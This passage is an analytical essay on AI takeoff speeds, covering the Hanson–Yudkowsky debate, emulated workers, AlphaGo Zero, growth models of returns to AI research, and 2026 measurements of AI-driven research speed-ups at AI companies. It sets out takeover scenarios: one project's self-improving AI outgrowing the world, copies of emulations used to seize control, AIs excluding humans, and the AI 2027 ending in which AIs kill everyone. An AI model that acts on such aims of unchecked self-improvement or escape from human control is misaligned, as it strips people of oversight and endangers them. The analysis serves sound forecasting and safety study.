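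Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved Engelbart's project, even if Engelbart could have travelled forward in time to see modern software. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users. If a team with that much of a head start didn't come close to taking over the world, he saw little reason to expect that a small team with an AI would.

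Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting saves time at the keyboard but does little for the thinking that produces a good idea. A tool that seems to make an inventor 20% more productive might therefore speed up invention by only 2%. Engelbart's team also depended on outsiders for most of its progress. If a firm makes only 1% of the advances it uses, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%.

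This calculation explains Engelbart's failure well, and Hanson could have used it himself. It implies that a project can get ahead of the rest of the world only if it produces most of its own progress. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI could reach that point while everyone else was still behind.

### Many details or a few insights

Hanson thought a single AI could not outgrow the rest of the world, because a capable mind contains too much to be developed in isolation. In a 1999 essay that he reprinted during the debate, he argued that futurists habitually imagine things as more self-sufficient than they turn out to be, such as space colonies that need nothing from Earth and small factories that can make anything. He put the lone AI in the same category. People in rich countries depend on a worldwide division of labour, and he expected future software to depend on it too.

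Hanson returned to the point in 2010 with a parody about cities. The land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, largely because of how the people there are organised. He imagined somebody discovering a deep mathematical theory of cities, using it to design a perfect one, and spending the profits on conquering the world. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because cities work by getting a great many details right, and no single insight can supply them all, which he thought was also true of minds.

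Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, Lenat's database of common sense. Lenat believed that knowledge matters more than architecture, and Hanson found this plausible. If Lenat was right, a team that discovered a better architecture would still have to acquire the knowledge. Hanson expected that anyone running a serious AI project would want to import what Cyc contained.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He suggested replacing every English word in a program with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, while Cyc would be left with a little arithmetic and logic. Hanson replied that a person who heard and spoke random strings instead of words couldn't hold a conversation either. His reply shows that the test is unfair to any system that works through language, but not that Cyc understood its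 sentences.

### Emulated workers

Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive before hand-written AI. He took the slow progress of AI research at face value and accepted the opinion of most older researchers that success was many decades away. Trends in computing and brain scanning suggested that emulation would take between two and six decades. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he described how it might happen:

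1. When an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try.
2. Most fail within ten years, but one eventually produces an emulation that is sane and cooperative. There are few ways to do this, so its closest rival is probably not much more than a year behind.
3. The leader looks for ways to run the emulation on less hardware. The first savings are large and easy, and later ones are harder to find.
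4. Once an emulation costs less than a skilled worker's wages, somebody starts selling them. Customers and regulators take months or years to adjust.
5. Emulated workers take over most jobs, including the design of better emulations, and the whole economy grows much faster.

In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he put the new doubling time at roughly a month. Factories could produce emulated workers as fast as they could build the machines to run them, so these workers' wages would fall to near subsistence and humans would lose their jobs. He thought humans who owned capital could still become very rich.

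Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, argued that emulation might itself cause a sudden local takeoff. When emulations become cheaper than human researchers, the project that made them no longer has to hire people. It can copy its best engineers. Shulman described the result with three quantities. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years that the project has already spent on improving emulations, *h* the amount of hardware it has, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

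ds/dt = h·e

where *e* depends on *s*, because past research makes emulations more efficient. With little hardware, an improvement adds only a few researchers, and the growing difficulty of the work may cancel the gain. With a great deal of hardware, the same improvement adds millions.

The project would therefore try to get hardware quickly. A government could give it much of the nation's computing power. A private firm might sell music and games written by its emulations, or make secret deals with a few billionaires. A project that had employed thousands of people of mixed ability could soon have millions of copies of its best ones.

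Shulman overstated his case when he added that steady growth would require a very particular relation between *e* and *s*. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, research doubles at a steady rate with any amount of hardware, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as fast. His model gives a good reason to expect a burst of progress after a large purchase of computers, but it doesn't show that moderate growth would be a coincidence.

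Hanson's main reply was that a firm that puts its emulations to work on research gives up the rent it could have charged for them, so they are not cheap to the firm just because it made them. He added that other wealthy firms can invest in research too. Shulman answered that the leading firm could not safely rent out its secret and that, while it alone knew how to make cheap emulations, its money would buy far more research than anyone else's.

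They also disagreed about loyalty. Shulman thought that copies of one carefully chosen person would be unusually united, because they would share the same aims and their owners could test them and regularly reset them to an earlier state. Hanson pointed out that twins fight and ideological movements split, and he expected firms to choose people for their sanity and earning power.

Shulman had a good answer to this. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a programmer called Alice, and then a new programming language makes copies of Bob more useful. In Hanson's economy, the company shuts down the Alices, who can no longer pay for their hardware. If they accept this, emulations must be extremely obedient, and a government could use them to take control of the world. If they resist, the human owners may lose everything. Either result undermines Hanson's picture of humans living comfortably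 on their investments.

Hanson thought this way of reasoning was dangerous. He argued that people who believe they are in a total war see any new technology as a weapon, and that if enough people believe this, they will start a war. He called some of Shulman's comments "crazy paranoid rants". He was right that expecting a war can cause one, but his reply doesn't settle how large a lead the first project would have.

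On that point he conceded that if computers became cheap before anyone understood how to model a brain, the group that solved the last part of the modelling could suddenly run huge numbers of emulations and gain enormous wealth. If the modelling came first, emulations would start out slow and expensive and spread gradually as computers improved. Yudkowsky agreed that emulations running at a hundredth of human speed would give nobody a special advantage. For emulations, both men thought that much depended on whether software or hardware was the last obstacle.

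### Yudkowsky's case: progress that stays at home

Yudkowsky's argument was mainly about AI that people write directly. It started from the difference between a program that solves problems and one that changes how it solves them. Suppose somebody gives an AI the ordinary programming task of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI itself uses the old method, it can install the new one and think better afterwards. Human brains never redesigned themselves in this way, so Yudkowsky thought human growth was a poor guide to growth under an AI that could redesign itself.

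He next argued that a better design can be worth more than a great deal of accumulated knowledge. A human brain is only about three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the two species share most of their DNA. Yet four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person, and no amount of teaching lets them join in human science. A fairly small change in design made the difference. Hanson saw this as a one-time gain that came when brains became able to pass on culture. He credited culture, rather than the brain, with most of what people can do today.

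The evidence fits both views. Human culture could not have started without the right kind of brain, but people with nearly the same brains lived as foragers for tens of thousands of years before they built cities. This history makes it plausible that a few changes to an AI could produce a jump in ability, but it doesn't show that such changes remain to be found above the human level.

Yudkowsky's last argument was that AIs would find it hard to trade concepts and improvements with each other. If two AIs with different designs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and neither can simply copy the other's. In 2008, programmers could often get the data they needed ready-made, but hardly anyone bought ready-made pieces of thought for a new program. He expected improvements to an AI's own code to be just as hard to sell. If those improvements stay inside the AI that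 makes them, the further improvements they lead to will stay there too.

However, barriers to trade that stop a project from selling its improvements also stop it from buying anyone else's, so it has to make all its own progress. The barriers would keep an existing lead from shrinking, but they wouldn't help a small project grow faster than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's case for such rapid growth still depended on self-improvement being very powerful.

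Speed would make any lead more important. Yudkowsky imagined uploads running at ten thousand times human speed, so that fifty minutes gave them almost a year to work. If one country got a 50% faster design fifty minutes before its rivals, its uploads might find several more improvements before the others caught up. In the computer industry of 2008, a laboratory result of the same size could not be used until someone built a factory. He thought races would become more unstable as machines took over more steps in their own production.

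Yudkowsky also argued that sharing among AIs might not protect humans. Even if many AIs advanced together and traded freely, nobody could install their improvements in a human brain. Humans would be "like a country that no one can invest in", and the AIs might reach a compromise among themselves that left people out. If so, Hanson could be right about locality and the future could still be unsafe, though it would matter less which project came first.

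### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned partly from the games of human experts, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself. According to MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), it ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, passed the best human level after three days, and became the strongest version so far. It also had a simpler design than its predecessors.

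Yudkowsky, who wrote the essay, thought this supported his side in three ways:

- **Knowledge.** People had spent centuries working out how to play Go well. DeepMind threw all of that away, and the program got better. He took this as evidence against the idea that accumulated content would hold back a program with a good design.
- **Locality.** One laboratory had built the program without buying special parts from a large market. As MIRI put it, others could not copy it at once because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both.
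- **Speed.** In about two years, programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. This happened without any recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules are short and exact. A program can play millions of games against itself and determine with certainty who won each one. No comparable simulation exists for running a company or treating patients. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and answered that humans had the same rules and still needed centuries. That is a fair point about how fast machines can learn from a perfect simulator, but it doesn't show how they would learn without one.

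Hanson replied that one capable program built around one simple method is weak evidence of how complicated a broadly capable system has to be. He argued that large advances are rare, though he had never denied that small teams sometimes make them in a single product. He also argued that a system able to do most human work would need a great many tools.

Christiano made a different objection in a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how big a jump AlphaGo was, and asked him whether a graph of the quality of chess programs over time would show a visible jump from neural networks. Christiano also argued that Go had not been a competitive industry. A well-funded newcomer can leap ahead when few people are working on a problem and little money depends on it, but where many firms are already spending billions, somebody will probably have taken most of the easy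 gains.

This objection is stronger than the one about the rules of the game, because it explains both the jump in Go and why it might not recur in more valuable work. The objection would fail if the important advance came from a neglected line of research that looked unprofitable until it suddenly worked. AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence that one company could overtake the world economy, though it is good evidence that a machine can overtake centuries of human practice very quickly.

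### The record by late 2026

Hanson was wrong about emulations coming first. By December 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain, while AI programs were already doing a good deal of the programming and research that he had expected emulated workers to do. His predicted range for emulation runs until 2068, so he may still be right about the date. But he had relied on AI researchers who thought their field would take many decades, and it moved faster than they expected.

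Hanson's prediction about the gap between projects was more accurate. Several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have similarly capable leading models. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, trail the best ones by months. Hanson expected a lead of about a year among emulation projects, and the actual gap is close to that, largely for the reasons he gave. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and companies buy similar chips and start from similar designs.

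These comparisons cover only released models, and a company may have a much stronger unreleased one. A lead of a few months would also be decisive if an AI began to improve itself on a timescale of weeks. The close race is therefore good evidence about how AI develops while people do much of the work, but it doesn't rule out one project pulling away later.

Yudkowsky was right that the leading systems would be general. The leading models of 2026 can each write software, translate, and answer questions about law or medicine. He had compared a program with human-like skill in only one profession to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He also rejected the prediction that many specialised AIs would together do what no single one could, a view he attributed to Hanson while warning that he might have misunderstood him.

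Large language models became general by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, which partly supports Hanson and Lenat's emphasis on content. But nobody typed that knowledge in fact by fact, and Cyc did not become the foundation that Hanson had expected. A learning method that works on almost any text proved more useful than a carefully organised database. The result required both the method and the text, so it doesn't fully support either side.

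The record on trade is also mixed. As Yudkowsky predicted, developers still can't easily move a skill from one trained network to another of a different design. But they can copy a published method, download a whole model, or train one model on another's answers. Yudkowsky underestimated how much of a developer's advantage could spread to others in these ways.

In December 2008, Yudkowsky also wrote that it was possible, but unlikely, that programmers would push an AI fairly smoothly to average human ability while it still couldn't redesign itself, and that this would count against him "to some degree" (Hanson and Yudkowsky). Progress in the following years looked more like this than like a sudden FOOM. He ruled out the same kind of AI continuing smoothly past the most intelligent humans without ever exploding. That prediction is harder to score, because current models surpass experts at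 some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy.

Both men have since defended the core of their views. Yudkowsky has written that deep learning, the method behind today's models, became powerful and general faster than his 2008 arguments had suggested. He takes this as a sign that reality is even further from Hanson's position than his own view was. But several companies making rapid progress side by side supports only the claim that progress is rapid, not the separate claim that it is local.

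Hanson now allows that the next economy might run on AI less human than emulations. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that past trends suggest a transition of roughly a decade, which "seems plenty of time" for ordinary testing of computer systems to reveal problems with an AI's goals. The essay replies that he never explains why the next transition should follow the earlier pattern. His estimate rests on a handful of past transitions, and in all the human ones, people had to learn the new way of working.

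## Returns to research: from an intuition to growth models and measurements

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how powerful self-improvement would be without any way to measure it. Hanson expected an AI to use up its easy improvements, and Yudkowsky expected each improvement to help it find the next. Both happen in research, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. From 2010 onwards, philosophers, economists and forecasters turned this comparison into a number that people could try to estimate, and by 2026 AI companies were publishing data that bear on it.

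### An argument in premises

The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010) and filled in the step that Good had left out. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
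2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each claim assumes there are no obstacles, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in building the machines. Chalmers used "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument allows a takeoff of thirty years as well as one of thirty days.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they write a program, they can probably keep improving it by the same means. Ordinary reproduction also produces human-level minds, but parents can't get a more intelligent child by putting more work into the process.

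For the third premise, Chalmers relied on what he called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 73rd successor is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first AI. But if the gain shrinks by a tenth each time, to 9%, then 8.1% and so on, no successor reaches even three times the first AI's intelligence.

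His evidence was that small differences between people seem to make a large difference in what they can design. Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't link intelligence to design ability in general. Both objections are sound, and they leave the proportionality thesis unproven, though it is still a clear statement of what someone would have to show.

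### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave the question an economic form. He asked about the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, or how much additional capability results when gains in capability go into further research. He described three possible answers in terms of the multiplication factor *k*:

- **A fizzle** (*k* below 1). Exponentially more computing power brings only steady gains. Engineers could build a machine as able as von Neumann, but it would achieve less than he did because the easy discoveries are gone, and it might cost more than it earned.
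- **Combustion** (*k* slightly above 1). AIs gradually take over the world's intellectual work, and economic growth speeds up over years. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **An explosion** (*k* well above 1, with short rounds). One AI rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware, and doesn't have to wait for new chip factories before it improves again.

Self-improvement fizzles if, for example, the return on work is its natural logarithm. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work in itself gets back 6.908. If it adds that to the original 1,000 and invests the total, it gets back 6.915, and further attempts make almost no difference.

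Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though it might have if each gain in intelligence were far harder than the last. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but it is still useful evidence. Natural selection did not become more intelligent along the way, so the steady pace suggests that the problem did not become much harder. However, the evidence covers only the range up to human intelligence, and it comes from a lineage that had to succeed for anyone to be here to study it.

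He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would refute it. He did not claim to have settled the matter.

Bostrom put the same idea into a formula in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, as Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Three assumptions are enough to produce these figures:

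- People working alone would double the system's intelligence every eighteen months.
- The system starts out contributing as much design effort as they do, and its contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence.
- Recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so a system twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by one unit.

The formula is a good way to organise the question, but the answer depends mostly on the last assumption, about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stayed constant, growth would be exponential and would never reach infinity. If it rose in proportion to intelligence, the system would eventually gain about the same amount each month.

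Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, engineers might quickly find ways to simplify the first brain emulation, and an AI that had read little could read a whole library. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible, but points out that nobody has shown that they would continue for long, for example after the AI had finished reading the library.

### Five reasons for doubt

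Thorstad challenges the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence could grow so fast for so long.

He begins by arguing that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He also argues that rapid growth tends to end. A 1960 model of world population fitted past data well and predicted an infinite population in 2026, but growth slowed instead. He is right that rapid early growth doesn't show that growth will last. But it would be less extraordinary to claim that a much smaller explosion will squeeze ten years of progress into one and then stop, and even that would matter a great deal.

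His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, and replacing human researchers with AIs doesn't change that. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily caught fish go first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research.

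Bottlenecks are a further obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Yudkowsky partly answers this in his 2013 paper by arguing that an intelligent system looks for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium doesn't push a control rod back out. Any particular bottleneck is therefore less likely to hold, although there may be no quick way around some, such as the time it takes to build a factory.

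Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and chips can take only so much power without overheating. These limits count most against an explosion that needs better chips, and less against a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AIs improve only the algorithms. Software must have limits too, but such an explosion could still go a long way before reaching them.

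Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. He writes that if intelligence had risen in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

The chess example depends heavily on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. A program that gains 400 rating points every few years is therefore improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much research a machine can do, which is what an intelligence explosion requires.

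### The growth model

Economists already had growth models that combined growing research effort with ideas that become harder to find. Forecasters applied these models to AI and made one change: the research itself could produce more researchers.

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a fixed stock of chips. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *E* be research effort, and let *b* describe how quickly ideas become harder to find. Then

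dA/dt = E·A¹⁻ᵇ

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = E·A⁻ᵇ

When *b* is 0, a given amount of effort always produces the same percentage growth. Solomonoff assumed this in 1985, which is why his equations reached infinity so soon. When *b* is 1, effort has to double every time *A* doubles to maintain the same growth rate. If the number of human researchers is fixed and *b* is above 0, progress gradually slows.

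Now suppose that AIs do all the research. Effort then rises in proportion to *A*, so in suitable units *E* can be replaced by *A*:

growth rate = A¹⁻ᵇ

The growth rate rises as the software improves if *b* is less than 1, and falls if *b* is greater than 1. Forecasters usually write this in terms of *r* = 1/*b*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles once.

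Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1.2 that is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At *r* = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so each takes 35% more. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones go as follows:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16.2 months | 21.7 months | 53 years |
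| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 4.8 months | 2.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At *r* = 1.2 the equation reaches infinity after about nine years, so an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense can still be a soft takeoff. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it took one month, all ten would take a little over six months at the same *r*.

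In 1998, Yudkowsky placed the threshold for an intelligence explosion in the machine itself, at the point where a program understood its own design well enough to keep improving it. In the growth model, the threshold depends instead on the returns to research. An AI might be able to do everything an AI researcher does and still not cause an explosion, because research in its field yields too little progress.

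The model assumes that AIs do all the research, so the machine's abilities still matter. Suppose AIs do a share *f* of the research, people do the rest, and each contributes in proportion to its share. Effort then rises only as Aᶠ, and progress accelerates only if *f* is greater than 1/*r*. AIs would have to do more than 83% of the work at *r* = 1.2, but only more than a third at *r* = 3.

Economists often also correct for duplicated work. Researchers working at the same time repeat some of what the others do, so doubling their number may not double what they find. This correction makes the change from one doubling to the next smaller, but if *r* includes it, the dividing line is still 1.

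The model also changes how to interpret Thorstad's semiconductor example. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 21 times, or about once every two years. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore sustained about five doublings of the transistor count, so *r* was about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but transistor counts still grew faster than research effort, so progress would have accelerated if better chips had automatically supplied more researchers.

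Other fields show the opposite result. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose work Thorstad uses, estimated returns for the American economy as a whole that imply an *r* of about 0.3. The claim that ideas get harder to find is compatible with either result, so the argument has to rely on data about AI software.

### Estimates of *r*

Tom Davidson used the model in a forecast for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's intellectual tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His central value of *r* for software was 1.25, and his median estimate of takeoff time was about three years. His forecast includes growing investment and better chips as well as software, so the takeoff's speed doesn't come from self-improvement alone.

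To estimate *r*, researchers need to know how quickly software has improved and how quickly research effort has grown. They usually measure improvement by how much less computing power a new program needs to match an old one's score. They measure effort by the number of people or papers, or by spending.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) reviewed estimates of this kind. The estimates of *r* were about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. They thought *r* was probably above 1 for AI research as a whole, partly because measures of efficiency miss improvements that let a program do something new. A later model by Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The lower end of that range implies that progress slows sharply, and the upper end implies an explosion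 within a few years.

These estimates count only researchers, but AI companies in the past hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time. The estimates therefore credit researchers with discoveries that also needed the extra computers. Suppose that researchers and computers contributed equally and *r* appeared to be 1.2. If the number of AI researchers grew while the stock of computers stayed fixed, the effective value of *r* would be only 0.6, and progress would slow.

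Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It uses data on research staff, wages and computing from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, a laboratory can keep making more progress by adding researchers alone. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power eventually caps research effort, whatever *r* is.

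When they counted all the computing power a company could use for experiments, they estimated an elasticity of about 2.6, which means that researchers can easily replace computers. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to grow with the size of the largest models, the estimate was close to zero, which means that researchers can hardly replace computers.

The disagreement is ultimately about whether small experiments show what will work at full size. If they do, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and AIs can run more of them on the same chips. If they don't, thousands of AI researchers will have to wait for the same few large training runs. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle this, particularly since none of the companies suddenly gained a large number of researchers without also gaining computers.

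The time that tests take is a more general version of the bottleneck. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulated researchers choosing which hypotheses to test. More intelligent researchers chose better, but each test took the same time for everyone. A researcher who always chose well was at most ten times as fast as one who chose well a tenth of the time and otherwise guessed, because better choices only avoid wasted tests. When each test took a hundred times as long, even the researcher who always chose well needed about 95 times as long to finish.

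The simulation supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, but it assumes that a cleverer researcher can't design a shorter test. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker for purely digital work. Many software experiments take minutes, while training a large model takes weeks or months, so AI research falls between the simulation's two cases.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known attempt to turn such numbers into a story was *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. The scenario follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose AIs gradually take over its research. *AI 2027* describes the effect with a *progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 3 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in three weeks without it.

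OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By March the company has AIs that program better than any person, and the multiplier is 4. It reaches about 50 in September, and by the end of the year the company has a superintelligence. In one ending the AIs kill everyone, and in the other the company slows down in time to keep control.

The authors estimated the pace by asking how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then dividing the answer by the multiplier they expected at that stage. A jump in the multiplier from 4 to 50 in half a year therefore depends on their judgement that returns to research would remain high. The scenario attaches a date to each of these assumptions, which makes them unusually easy to check.

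In December 2025 the authors published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the programming. Within a year, measurements from inside the companies suggested that their earlier, higher estimate of this speedup had been right.

### What the companies measured

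OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examined how the company's own researchers use AI agents. The figures for tasks that agents completed without help, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives them, are:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

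*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. Researchers had also changed which tasks they gave the agents, so part of the improvement may come from better delegation.

These figures show how much of the research AIs can do, which corresponds to *f* in the growth model. They don't measure *r*, because they don't show how much faster the company's models improved as a result. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day for each researcher, eleven times as much as before, but an agent may run for hours without producing anything useful. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement. The company had sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the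 researchers credited people with the ideas in that sample. They also said that the company's programming agent had helped to produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI had published similar data in September. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that researchers were running more experiments than ever but also had much more computing power, so nobody could tell how much of the increase came from the agents. An estimate of *r* would have the same problem.

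METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came closer to measuring progress itself. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to The Rundown AI, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

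The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check this judgement.

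*AI 2027* had imagined a doubling of speed for about this time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario and thinks that a simple extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. He notes that many forecasters had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

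The extrapolation needs an assumption about *r* that can't be inferred from the speed-up. When AIs first take over part of the research, effort rises and progress speeds up whatever *r* is, so the early stages can look the same whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.2. If *r* is 0.7, the gain fades once there is no more work to hand over, because the remaining ideas become harder to find faster than the researchers improve. If *r* is 1.2, progress continues to accelerate.

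METR's finding of no strong diminishing returns or obvious bottlenecks is more relevant because it concerns the returns directly. It is evidence for a higher *r*, or at least against an early slowdown. But Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, METR looked only about a year ahead, and its data came from a period when the company was still adding computers.

According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. If one nevertheless treats 26% as *f*, progress would sustain its own acceleration only if *r* were almost 4. On this rough calculation, most of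 the speed-up so far came from handing more work to AI, and the feedback loop in the growth model had barely begun.

Faster programming doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Thomas Kwa of METR has analysed the case in which faster programming leaves the rest of a researcher's job unchanged. If that other work is essential and originally took half their time, even instantaneous programming can at most double their output. The share of a company's code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to *f*.

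In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the term covered AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. This is a much weaker sense than Yudkowsky's, since people remain in charge of the work at every step. The remark doesn't measure the company's returns to research, so it can't change an estimate of *r*.

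### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects by itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

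They agreed much less about what would happen after automation. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models and may know more, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress and who profit from it. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

Most participants talked as though automating research would naturally lead to an intelligence explosion. In the growth model, this happens only if *r* is above 1, so their agreement about automation doesn't show that they agree about returns. The sample may also lean towards people who take the idea seriously. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and the interviewers found ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations.

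Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use. They mentioned the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or to run its own experiments. If they are right, outsiders won't be able to test the models whose progress would reveal *r*.

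## The case for gradual progress

The growth model in which the outcome depends on *r* assumes that software improves smoothly. If a single discovery could carry an AI from modest ability to far beyond human ability, the model would not predict it, whatever the value of *r*. Yudkowsky expected something like this. His main opponent on this point from 2018 was Paul Christiano, who led AI alignment research at OpenAI and expected progress without large jumps.

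Progress without jumps can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. Davidson's three-year takeoff is continuous in this sense, and he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after it.

### Four years before one

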